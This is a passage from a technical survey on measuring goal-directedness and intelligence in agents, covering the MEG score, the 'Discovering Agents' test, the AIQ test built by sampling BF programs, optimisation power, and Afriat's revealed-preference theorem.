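Methods that split the problem into small steps do better, as with the volume of a thin cone. Here, they gradually give the observed actions more influence. But they must still find the goals that fit those actions. In the example above, a goal that is almost right cannot be told apart from any other wrong goal, so the search could find the right ones only by chance. The search is easier on real grids, because a goal one cell away from the magenta balloon predicts nearly the same moves and can lead the search to the balloon.

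Even an exact integral would depend on how widely the prior spreads its weight across goals. If we double the range of possible goals and none of the new ones fits the run, the ranking of the old goals stays the same, but M_g halves, and so do the odds that the system is an agent. A prior broad enough to include every possible goal can therefore lead us to classify a system that clearly pursues a goal as a device, even though the right goal still explains the run better than any other goal.

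## Can one search for the best-fitting utility function instead?

Taking the maximum over goals instead of the average avoids the penalty for a broad prior, since adding bad goals leaves the best fit unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) used this idea to define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A policy's MEG is how much better than chance we can predict the policy by assuming it noisily maximises a given utility function. If the utility function is unknown, MEG is the highest score of any function in a chosen class.

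### Noisy maximisers

Perfect maximisation is too strict a hypothesis, because a single mistake would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider every achievable level of expected utility, from the worst to the best. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it. Using this policy to predict the agent's behaviour assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence.

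This approach comes from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart developed to infer rewards from behaviour. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty about each action, given what the agent knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the ordinary entropy of a whole run is unsuitable because it also counts the randomness of the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) still uses Ziebart's principle, on the grounds that it picks the least biased explanation of the data.

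In an MDP, exactly one policy has the most entropy at each level of utility. These policies form a family with a single setting, the rationality parameter β:

π_β(a | s) = exp(β Q_β(s, a)) / sum over a′ of exp(β Q_β(s, a′))

Here Q_β(s, a) is roughly the utility the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. As β grows, it favours better actions more strongly, until at infinity it takes only the best ones. A negative β favours worse actions. When β is positive, the agent is less likely to make mistakes that lose more utility, whereas in the grid experiments of Orseau and colleagues all wrong moves were equally likely.

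The MEG of a policy π for a known utility function U is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of the average, over runs of π, of the sum over steps t of [ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/|A|)]

where |A| is the number of available actions. The first logarithm measures how well the noisy maximiser predicts each action, and the second how well random guessing does. The result is in nats.

### The mouse and the cheese

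In the main example of MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor and observes whether some cheese is to its left or right. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8.

A noisy maximiser goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when e^2β = 4, so β = ln 2. The maximiser's average log probability for the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln(1/2) = −0.69 for guessing. The MEG is therefore 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats.

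| Chance of going to the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −ln 2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely a policy's result is to be an accident. They add that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative for policies that do worse than random.

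The score also measures evidence. Over 50 trials, the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time typically produces 50 × 0.193 = 9.6 nats of evidence, or odds of about 15,000 to 1 for the noisy maximiser over a mouse that tosses a coin.

Searching over β makes the score independent of the units of utility, because doubling the utilities just halves the best-fitting β. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the average log probability of the choices of a mouse that always takes the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, making it look more goal-directed. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, the same change would lower the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than guessing.

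### Finding the best β

With several decisions in a row, an algorithm called soft value iteration finds the noisy maximiser for a given β. It starts at the last step, where the value of an action is just its expected reward, and works backwards:

Q_β(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [reward + (1/β) × ln of the sum over a′ of exp(β Q_β(s′, a′))]

The logarithmic term is a soft maximum, which is close to the value of the best next action when β is large. When β is small and positive, the term also rises with the number of good actions available, because an agent that makes mistakes does better where several actions are good.

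The next step is to adjust β. The slope of the predictive accuracy has a simple form:

slope in β = expected utility of the observed policy − expected utility of π_β

If the agent gets more utility than the model, the model is not rational enough and β should rise; if the agent gets less, β should fall. The accuracy is a concave function of β, so the search cannot get stuck at a false peak. For a perfectly optimal policy the best β may be infinite, in which case the algorithm approaches the score without reaching it.

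At the best finite β, the model has the same expected utility as the agent. Known-goal MEG depends on the policy only through this expected utility. When we add up the log probabilities over a run, the soft values of successive states cancel, leaving β times the agent's expected utility minus a quantity that depends only on β. Two agents with the same expected utility therefore get the same score, even if they never choose the same action. The score is the amount of randomness that any agent must give up to reach that expected utility.

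This provides the scale that raw utility lacked in the two-room flat. Suppose half the runs start in each room and the reward after each move depends only on the cleaner's room. A cleaner that goes to the kitchen and stays there scores 0.69 per move, the maximum, for the kitchen reward. The cleaner that always moves scores 0 because it earns as much as one that decides by coin toss. It also scores 0 for every other pair of room rewards, just as it scored 0 on the coherence ratio.

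### Searching over goals

If the goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score over a class of utility functions:

MEG(π) = max over U in the class of MEG_U(π)

The class of utility functions may contain every function of some chosen variables. For the mouse, with the single variable "gets the cheese or not", only three functions matter, because all others are rescaled copies of them. One assigns higher utility to getting the cheese, one assigns higher utility to not getting it, and one assigns both the same utility.

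Larger problems have too many possible utility functions to list, so MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function by a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs a number. They start with random weights, then alternate between running soft value iteration and adjusting both β and the weights. The gradient for the weights has the same form as the one for β. Each adjustment to the weights raises the utility of states that the agent visits more often than the current model predicts, and lowers the utility of states it visits less often.

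The accuracy is generally not a concave function of the network's weights, so the search may stop at a local maximum. The utility function it finds still belongs to the class, so its score is a lower bound on the maximum over the class. A high score therefore shows that some utility function in the class predicts the behaviour well, but a low score might only mean that the search failed.

In large environments, soft values and expected utilities must be estimated from samples, so the lower bound becomes approximate. The network may then predict actions with a policy that isn't the true noisy maximiser for any utility function in the class, and this policy could predict the actions better than any true maximiser does. Random errors in the averages can also push the result above the true maximum.

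A similar problem arises when we have only recorded runs of the agent, not its policy. MacDermott and colleagues replace the average over the policy with an average over the runs and call the result an unbiased estimate. That is true for a fixed utility function and β, but choosing the best β for the same runs biases the score upwards. If a mouse chooses by coin toss in each of ten trials, the estimate averages about 0.05 nats per trial, although the true score is 0. The bias could be much larger when fitting a neural network with thousands of weights, unless we compute the final score on fresh runs.

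MEG also makes no deduction for the complexity of the goal, so enlarging the class of goals can raise the score but never lower it. The method of Orseau and colleagues does make a deduction, because with N equally weighted goals, the log probability of the mixture can be up to ln N below that of the best goal. On a grid of 40 squares, the deduction is at most 3.7 nats if each goal is a single target square, and at most 27.7 nats if each goal marks every square as good or bad. The deduction applies only once, while the evidence grows with every run, so omitting it matters most when there are few runs.

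Several utility functions may tie for the best score. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to know the agent's goal, but it doesn't change the best score itself.

### What the theorems guarantee

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change if we add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by any number other than zero. That number may be negative, so the score treats maximising and minimising equally.

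MEG provably lies between zero and the sum of ln |A| over all decisions. Uniformly random behaviour scores zero, and a policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal one or the only worst one. The limit grows with the length of the run, so scores from runs of different lengths are comparable only after each is divided by its number of decisions.

If the agent's decisions have no causal effect on what the utility function depends on, MEG is zero. All policies then have the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the uniform one, so assuming that the agent maximises this function predicts its behaviour no better than chance. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises problem cases of this kind. In one, a mouse looks for cheese in a grid that has none. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

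The paper objects that random wandering is then indistinguishable from pursuing the goal, and that zero is also the highest possible score. Both points are correct, but a zero is reasonable if MEG measures evidence, because no behaviour in these grids could be evidence of success. The case without cheese does expose a gap, because a mouse that methodically searches every corner scores zero for wanting cheese, although most observers would guess what it was looking for. We would have to put cheese in the grid to detect the goal.

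The last theorem concerns what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose an agent's decisions affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, so that once we know these variables, also knowing the decisions doesn't help us predict the target. The agent is then at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the target. To prove this, MacDermott and colleagues give each intermediate outcome a utility equal to the average utility of the target outcomes that follow from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so both give the same predictions.

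An agent with a goal for next week must therefore look goal-directed about the state of the world tomorrow. This is useful for monitoring, because we don't have to wait a week. But the variables must include everything about tomorrow that matters for next week, and we can't tell from the score whether the agent values tomorrow's state for its own sake.

### Walking past a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right one, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. At each step, with probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on cliff squares and −1 elsewhere.

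The first experiment took an optimal policy and made it act at random with probability ε. The known goal was the environment's reward. For the unknown goal, the researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 256 units several times, each time from different random weights, and averaged the results.

| ε | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
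| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall as the agent acts more randomly. The definition guarantees that they end up near zero, since no model can predict a nearly random policy much better than guessing. This part of the experiment therefore checks the code more than it tests the idea.

At ε = 0.1, the agent still takes the best action about nine times in ten, yet its score for the true reward is only 2.4, compared with 37.8 without random actions in the second experiment. A policy only 2.4 nats short of complete randomness over the whole run could get as much reward. The score is probably this low because of the kind of mistakes the agent makes. A noisy maximiser rarely makes mistakes that lose much reward, whereas this agent steps towards the cliff as readily as it takes a harmless detour. To allow for such steps, the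 fit has to lower β so far that it predicts little. The neural network can instead fit a utility function in which falling off the cliff is less bad, so it predicts the agent about ten times better than the true reward does.

The known-goal score rises slightly at ε = 0.9. If the random actions exclude the best one, as they did for Orseau and colleagues, an agent with four moves chooses them all equally often at ε = 0.75 and chooses its best move less often than the others above that. MEG would then count this avoidance as goal-directed.

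In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to k squares along the top row and the last column.

| Goal squares in each direction, k | MEG, known goal | MEG, unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The known-goal score roughly halves between k = 1 and k = 4, though it rises a little at the last step. When the goal is larger, more policies do well on it, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The unknown-goal score stays high because the optimal policy still heads for the same few nearest squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy and predicts the route more precisely. The search can therefore find a narrower goal than the one the agent was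 optimised for, so the fitted function may not be the agent's real objective.

The first row can also be used to check the search. The environment's reward depends only on which of 40 squares the agent is in, so a network with 256 hidden units should be able to represent it. If so, the true unknown-goal score is at least 37.8, and the average search result was about 9% below that. In a larger environment, there would be no known answer to compare with.

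### What the score depends on

Computing MEG requires access to the environment, because the algorithm must try other policies to learn what a noisy maximiser would do. Recorded runs can replace access to the agent's policy, and the algorithm doesn't need an explicit causal model.

The method requires little computation in small MDPs. In Taxi, one pass of soft value iteration over a full run takes about 600,000 updates, and each adjustment of β or the network's weights needs one such pass. Environments with camera images or many interacting objects have far too many states for this, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be intractable there. There is some reason for optimism, since Gleave and Toyer describe related methods that already infer rewards in simulated robot control, although Bayesian versions have worked only in fairly simple environments. But those methods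 only have to produce a useful reward function, whereas calculating MEG requires accurate probabilities.

A second agent also complicates the calculation. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes two mice in one grid that watch and adapt to each other, and argues that this mutual influence makes the calculation intractable. We can treat the second mouse as part of the environment if its policy is fixed. But if it adapts, changing the first mouse's policy also changes the environment, so the noisy maximiser is no longer well defined without assumptions about how the second mouse responds.

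The choice of variables can matter more than any of this. An agent's score may be misleadingly low if the agent cares about something that wasn't measured. The score may also change if an outcome is recorded as yes or no instead of in fine detail. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend reading MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't establish that an agent has no goal.

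MEG also does not distinguish a lack of purpose from a lack of skill. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. An agent scores 1 if it fully uses its capabilities, however limited they are, 0 if its performance is random, and below 0 if it does worse than random. This method requires separate measurements of the relevant capabilities.

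The score also depends on which states the agent visits. The cleaner that stays in whichever room it starts in scores 0.69 per move, the maximum, if every run starts in the kitchen. If half the runs start in the hall, it scores 0 for every pair of room rewards. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores, for instance if they differ only in the first state and then spend their time in different regions.

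A good fit in familiar states may also fail to predict behaviour elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on such predictions even when the agent is competent and the observer knows its utility function. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for a disease and knows exactly how each affects its usual patients. It then meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit everything observed so far, but the first treatment is better for the new patients under one model and the second is better under the other. Nobody can tell from past behaviour which model the system uses. The paper also derives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision, which tends to hold when the new circumstances were common in the past data.

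Looking inside the system might help. MacDermott and colleagues hope to fit utility functions to a neural network's hidden states instead of to states of the world. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* supplements behavioural tests by decoding an agent's internal map and plans.

### Would it act differently if its actions had other effects?

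MEG grew out of the test in "Discovering Agents" of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so right is the better choice. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left most of the time and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, a mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left. It also starts choosing left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slips the wrong way. If both change, it chooses right.

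Further experiments distinguish the mouse's goals from its means of achieving them. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position was only a means. MEG's theorem on pseudo-terminal goals leaves this distinction open.

The general algorithm changes one feature of the environment at a time, holding everything else fixed, and records which decision rules respond. Kenton and colleagues prove that it finds all the agents and their utilities under five assumptions. Two of these assumptions are that every agent responds optimally to each change and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. If an assumption is false, the result can fail. For example, the algorithm identifies a human and a robot that share a goal as a single agent.

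Whether a system is an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary, as with a trained network and its training process. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps operating as before. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so only the thermostat and its design process together form an agent.

MacDermott and colleagues object that this test sorts systems into agents and non-agents without degrees, and they consider it more theoretical than practical. They also object that it requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", the rules by which the other variables behave. The same causal model can be written with or without such variables, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them. They concede, however, that MEG may not generalise beyond the situations it was measured in, and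 suggest computing it in deliberately altered environments.

The mouse on ice is simple enough to try this, by comparing the mouse with a wind-up toy that always turns right. In the original set-up both always go right, so both get the maximum MEG of 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese. If the cheese is instead usually on the right in half of the trials and usually on the left in the other half, and the mouse knows which applies, the mouse still scores 0.69. The toy's score drops to 0 because it gets the cheese half the time, no more often than it would by choosing at random.

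## Can program complexity be approximated by sampling programs?

Unlike MEG, the exact definitions penalise complexity, but they rely on program lengths that are incomputable. If the complexities serve only as weights in an average, sampling programs at random avoids the need to compute them, because short programs are drawn more often than long ones.

### Random bits as weights

Suppose a reference machine runs programs written in bits, and no program is the beginning of another, so each one has a definite end. If we choose each bit by coin toss until a program is complete, we draw any particular ℓ-bit program with probability 2^−ℓ. A particular 10-bit program appears about once in a thousand draws, and a particular 20-bit program about once in a million. To estimate an average that weights each program by 2^−ℓ, we can draw programs this way, run them and take the ordinary average of the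 results, without calculating any complexities.

Sampling programs at random changes the weights somewhat, because every program that produces an environment adds to its weight, while the formula for universal intelligence counts only the shortest. If the shortest program has 20 bits and a thousand others have 25 bits each, the environment comes up about 32 times as often as it would from its shortest program alone.

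Some programs never stop, so the test also needs a time limit. Discarding the programs that exceed it means the average covers only those that finish in time. Raising the limit includes more of the programs that eventually stop, but no general method can determine how many are still missing.

### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Shane Legg and Joel Veness built a working test by sampling programs in 2011. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* calls the test's score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Like universal intelligence, AIQ measures success rather than goal-directedness.

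The environments are random programs in BF, a tiny programming language by Urban Müller. Its eight symbols move a pointer along a tape of cells, increase or decrease the current cell by 1, read an input, write an output, and open or close a loop. Legg and Veness added a symbol that puts a random value in the current cell, and another symbol marks the end of the program. BF suits sampling because every string of its symbols is a valid program.

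At each step, the program's input tape holds the agent's latest action and its earlier ones. The program then runs for up to 1,000 computation steps. The first symbol it writes is the reward, rescaled to between −100 and 100, and the second is the agent's observation. In the standard setting, every cell holds a number from 0 to 4. For example, the program `,+.#` reads the action, adds 1, writes the result and ends. Action 3 becomes 4 and earns 100, while action 4 wraps round to 0 and earns −100. An agent that tries each action a few times can learn to keep choosing 3.

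A random bit at the start of each program decides whether all its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average. The score of an agent π over N sampled programs is

AIQ(π) = (1/N) × sum over the N programs of the average reward per interaction

The original definition allows only environments whose rewards never total more than 1, but nobody can check this for an arbitrary program. Discounting would keep the total finite, but it gives the least weight to late interactions, when the agent has learned the most. Legg and Veness therefore used undiscounted rewards over fixed-length episodes of up to 100,000 interactions.

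They discarded programs that lacked a read or a write instruction, and those that exceeded the time limit in any interaction. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit. If an agent scores 50 on these, its average with the other 10% included could be anywhere from 35 to 55. But raising the time limit had no measurable effect on the scores, so the real error is probably much smaller.

### Getting more from each sample

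Since rewards lie between −100 and 100, the standard error of a score from 10,000 independent programs is at most 1 point. An error of 1 point is too large to distinguish similar agents, and each episode takes a long time to simulate.

Legg and Veness used stratified sampling to reduce the error. They grouped programs by length and by certain patterns of symbols, then took most of their samples from groups that were common and in which the agent's rewards varied most. They weighted each group's average by its share of all programs, so the uneven sampling did not bias the final score. The method reduced the error about as much as taking four times as many samples would have. For one agent, it cut the share of runs that used programs of ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%.

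They also ran every program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that some of the luck cancelled out. This greatly improved the estimate for the random agent, but for the other agents it typically helped less than taking 1.5 times as many samples would have.

The best way to compare two agents is to test both on the same programs and estimate the difference in their scores directly. If each score has a standard error of 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard error of about 0.45, compared with 1.41 for separate samples.

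### The agents and their scores

Besides the random agent, Legg and Veness tested five learners. Freq ignores observations, records the average reward of each action, and usually picks the action with the highest average. Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, and HLQ(λ) also adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

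With 100,000 interactions, the scores rose in that order, from Freq to MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter episodes, all the scores were lower, and the ranking stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, whose complex model is slow to learn.

Ondřej Vadinský later repeated the experiment with newly drawn programs. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, gives the differences between his best scores and the original ones, with confidence intervals:

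| Agent | 1,000 interactions | 10,000 interactions | 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The ranking by best score was the same as before. In the last column, the four simpler agents all score about one point lower than in the original, perhaps because the new sample of programs was slightly harder. MC-AIXI's score differs more, but Vadinský did not know its original settings.

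Those settings greatly affect the AIQ score. Vadinský tried 840 configurations of MC-AIXI, which averaged 47.5 points at 100,000 interactions. Those that planned one step ahead averaged 39.8, and those that planned two to five steps ahead averaged 49.5. One group of 16 configurations averaged 26.8. An AIQ score therefore describes one configuration of an agent, and finding an agent's best score takes a long search.

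Legg and Veness found that using 2, 10 or 20 symbols per cell instead of 5 slowed learning but otherwise changed the results little. Vadinský, however, found that the number of symbols, which is also the number of available actions, changed the agents' ranking. Scores fell as the number of actions grew, except for Freq's, and MC-AIXI's fell most. He suggests he may have tuned the agents too closely to the five-symbol setting. Larger observations made little difference.

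### What the random programs contain

A sample of programs can be inspected, unlike an infinite sum. In *Using Semantic Analysis to Improve Environments in the AIQ Test*, Vadinský (2018) searched 200,000 programs for telltale patterns of symbols. In about 17% of them the reward was always random, so no agent could average above zero on these programs, and even a perfect agent could not score above about 83 on the whole test. In about another 34% the reward depended on the action in a trivial way, as in `,+.#`, so these programs test only the ability to find the best action. Together, the two groups make up about half of the test.

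About 74% of the programs also contain useless instructions, which change a value that the program then overwrites. These instructions make the programs longer than necessary, so program length is a poor guide to an environment's complexity.

Vadinský wrote a filter that cut the share of programs with purely random rewards to 4%. The average score at 100,000 interactions then rose by 8.7 points. Dropping environments where every agent scores zero would raise an average of 55 by about that much, so the filter may have done little more than multiply every agent's score by the same factor.

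Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two deep reinforcement learning methods, VPG and PPO. Both learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning at first, but with enough training their best scores were comparable, possibly because the sampled environments are too simple to reward a more powerful learner. Vadinský (2018) raised the same possibility in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, after finding only small differences between agents. He considers the test reliable but sensitive to its settings. In a survey of the alternatives, *Přehled přístupů k vyhodnocování inteligence umělých systémů* (2018), he still judged it the best candidate for a practical test of general intelligence.

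### Compressors and lists of small programs

The length of a sampled program is only an upper bound on the complexity of the environment it describes. Some researchers estimate complexity directly instead.

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado measured the complexity of sequences for the C-test, which asks for the next letter in a sequence. They listed the programs of a very simple machine in order of length and looked for the shortest one that produced each sequence. This search gives an exact answer for that machine, as long as it can run every shorter program to the end or rule it out. But the computation required grows exponentially with program length. As Legg and Veness point out, establishing the complexity of a 15-symbol program took more than two trillion runs, and many AIQ programs are longer than that.

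Hector Zenil and colleagues run a large enumeration of very small Turing machines, count how often each string comes out, and take minus the logarithm of a string's frequency as its complexity. They can reuse the same counts for many strings. This is program sampling with an almost complete sample. There are about 27 trillion two-symbol machines with five states, yet their outputs include every binary string only up to a length of 11 bits. Longer strings must be cut into blocks, and the method then misses patterns that extend beyond a block, except for exact repeats.

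Using a compressor takes much less computation than sampling programs. Hernández-Orallo's group later built interactive tests from environments with 3, 6 or 9 states and estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a written description of it with gzip. Because gzip detects repeated text and uneven letter frequencies but not meaning, two descriptions of the same environment can get different estimates.

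Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, checked whether such a test places people and Q-learning correctly on one scale. It did not, since people did no better than simple Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect this is because the rewards followed a simple random pattern, which suits algorithms better than people.

Another option is to add the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, as Leonid Levin proposed. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) apply this to games written in a special description language. They use the length of the description as written rather than the length of the shortest possible one, so the result can be computed. They propose sampling games with weights based on this measure, which gives a usable estimate at any moment and a better one the longer the test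 runs. The slowest games rarely come up, but which games count as simple depends on the description language.

### Optimisation power

AIQ is an average of bounded rewards, so every sampled program helps to estimate it. Sampling works much less well for optimisation power, an idea of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that expresses how rare it is to do as well as a given agent. For policies, we fix a utility function and a distribution from which to draw policies, and define

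optimisation power of π = −log2(share of drawn policies with at least the expected utility of π)

Each additional bit of optimisation power halves the share of policies that do at least as well. In the two-room flat with a reward for time in the kitchen, going to the kitchen and staying there is the best of the four policies. If all four are equally likely, it has an optimisation power of 2 bits. Always moving has log2(4/3), or about 0.4 bits, because three of the four policies, including itself, do at least as well. Going to the hall and staying there has 0 bits because all four policies do at least as well.

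Unlike raw utility, optimisation power has a natural zero and does not change if we rescale the utility function, but it depends on the distribution we sample from. In Taxi, if every policy is equally likely, the only optimal policy would have an optimisation power of about 1,292 bits. If we sample random programs instead, a short planning program that performs as well comes up far more often, and the optimisation power is at most that program's length in bits.

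Optimisation power is related to Kosoy's score, as she noted when she first proposed the score. The first term of her formula is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as π. If that program is L bits long, it alone accounts for 2^−L of all draws, so the optimisation power is at most L. Subtracting the length of any description of the goal and prior from the optimisation power therefore gives a lower bound on her score.

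In practice, the time limit undermines this bound. If a discarded program would have done as well as π given more time, counting it as a failure makes the share too small and the optimisation power too large. The time limit removes the slow, short planners that keep Kosoy's score low.

### Why a million samples stop at 20 bits

With a million draws, the smallest nonzero share we can estimate is one in a million, which corresponds to 19.9 bits. If no drawn policy does as well as the agent, we can only conclude, at 95% confidence, that the agent's optimisation power is above about 18.3 bits, so the true value could be 25 bits or 1,000.

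The limit for precise estimates is even lower. A 10% error requires about 100 successes, and a million draws produce that many only up to about 13 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of draws needed, so measuring 40 bits with the same precision would take about 10^14 draws. An estimate of 20 bits is of little use as a lower bound on Kosoy's score, because describing almost any goal and prior takes more than that.

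Orseau and colleagues' ideal device mixture has the same problem. If the only program that predicts a run well is 60 bits long, we would have to draw about 10^18 programs to find it.

Engineers use a method called splitting to estimate the chance of failures too rare to observe directly. It works in stages. We would draw 1,000 policies, keep the better half, and replace the rest with slightly altered copies of the survivors, accepting only copies that score above the median. We would then repeat the process. Measuring 40 bits would take about 40 rounds and 40,000 policies. If the copies in each round were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.3 bits.

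This requires a gradual path from bad policies to good ones. If a policy gets no reward until it delivers a passenger, almost all policies tie for last and there is no better half to keep. Copying also works poorly for random programs, because changing one symbol in a BF program can change everything it does. The survivors may then be near-copies of a few lucky draws, and the error could be much larger than 0.3 bits.

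We could also use importance sampling, which draws policies from a sampler that favours good ones, such as a partly trained agent, and reduces the weight of each to correct for the bias. If the sampler misses an entirely different way of doing well, the estimated share will be too small, which makes the agent look more impressive than it is.

### Whose programs are short?

All of these weights depend on the programming language. Environments built from lists have short programs in Lisp, while those with logical rules have short programs in Prolog. Switching languages changes description complexity by a bounded amount, which hardly matters for a string of a million bits. In a weighted average, however, a shift of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 1,000. The bound is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, usually much more than 10 bits.

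As Leike and Hutter point out, nobody has found a comparable guarantee for AIXI, and their example in which AIXI imagines a hell shows how much a bad choice of machine can matter. Ranking agents still requires some choice of weights, because Leike and Hutter prove that, over all computable environments, no policy does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some.

Legg and Veness accept that bad reference machines exist, but expect a simple and natural one to give sensible results. They find it somewhat encouraging that BF was the first and only one they tried. Reversing the order of reward and observation, or changing the size of the observations, left the results much the same. But these are small variations on one language, and Vadinský's experiment with the number of actions shows that even such a variation can change the ranking. Legg and Veness also argue that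 very powerful agents would do well on any machine if they could first practise on sample environments, but this doesn't help to rank weaker agents.

A more ambitious reply is to choose a machine that resembles the world the agents will face, such as one with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Legg and Veness considered this much harder to build. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the reference machine for a new version of the C-test. The programs are prompts in ordinary language. A prompt's length in bits is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its text, so common phrases are short. He adds the logarithm of the number of tokens (word fragments) the model processes in carrying out the prompt to this length. If the text has a probability of 2^−40 and the model processes 1,024 tokens, the total is 40 + 10 =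 50 bits.

The puzzle "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" then has a short program, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Finding the shortest prompt is still intractable, so another language model searches for short ones, and the result is an upper bound. The estimates are still informative, since with a 14-billion-parameter reference model, estimated puzzle difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with twelve language models' performance.

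Hernández-Orallo regards the model's knowledge of human culture as an advantage because it provides a shared background for judging simplicity. The same method could measure the length of a goal written in English. "Win at Go" would then be a simple goal because people often write about winning at Go, regardless of how many agents pursue it.

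## Can closeness be measured without assuming which goals are likely?

Most of the measures so far need weights for goals, programs or environments, and the results change with the weights. Economists who study consumers avoid this by asking whether any utility function fits a person's choices and, if none does, how much would have to change before one did. MEG also considers many utility functions, but it has to search them for the best fit. For purchases, a theorem lets economists check directly for contradictions instead.

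### Afriat's theorem

The data list the prices at each purchase and the bundle of goods the buyer chose. Suppose the buyer paid 9 for bundle x when bundle y would have cost 6. The buyer could have afforded y, so economists say that x is directly revealed preferred to y. The preference is strict because y was cheaper. If x is revealed preferred to y and y to z, then x is also revealed preferred to z.

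The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires the buyer's choices to be consistent. If x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, the buyer must never choose y when x is strictly cheaper.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function under which no affordable bundle was better than the one chosen. The function can be continuous, concave and increasing in every good. Conversely, anyone who maximises a utility function and always wants more satisfies GARP. Without the requirement of always wanting more, a function that gives every bundle the same utility would fit any purchases.

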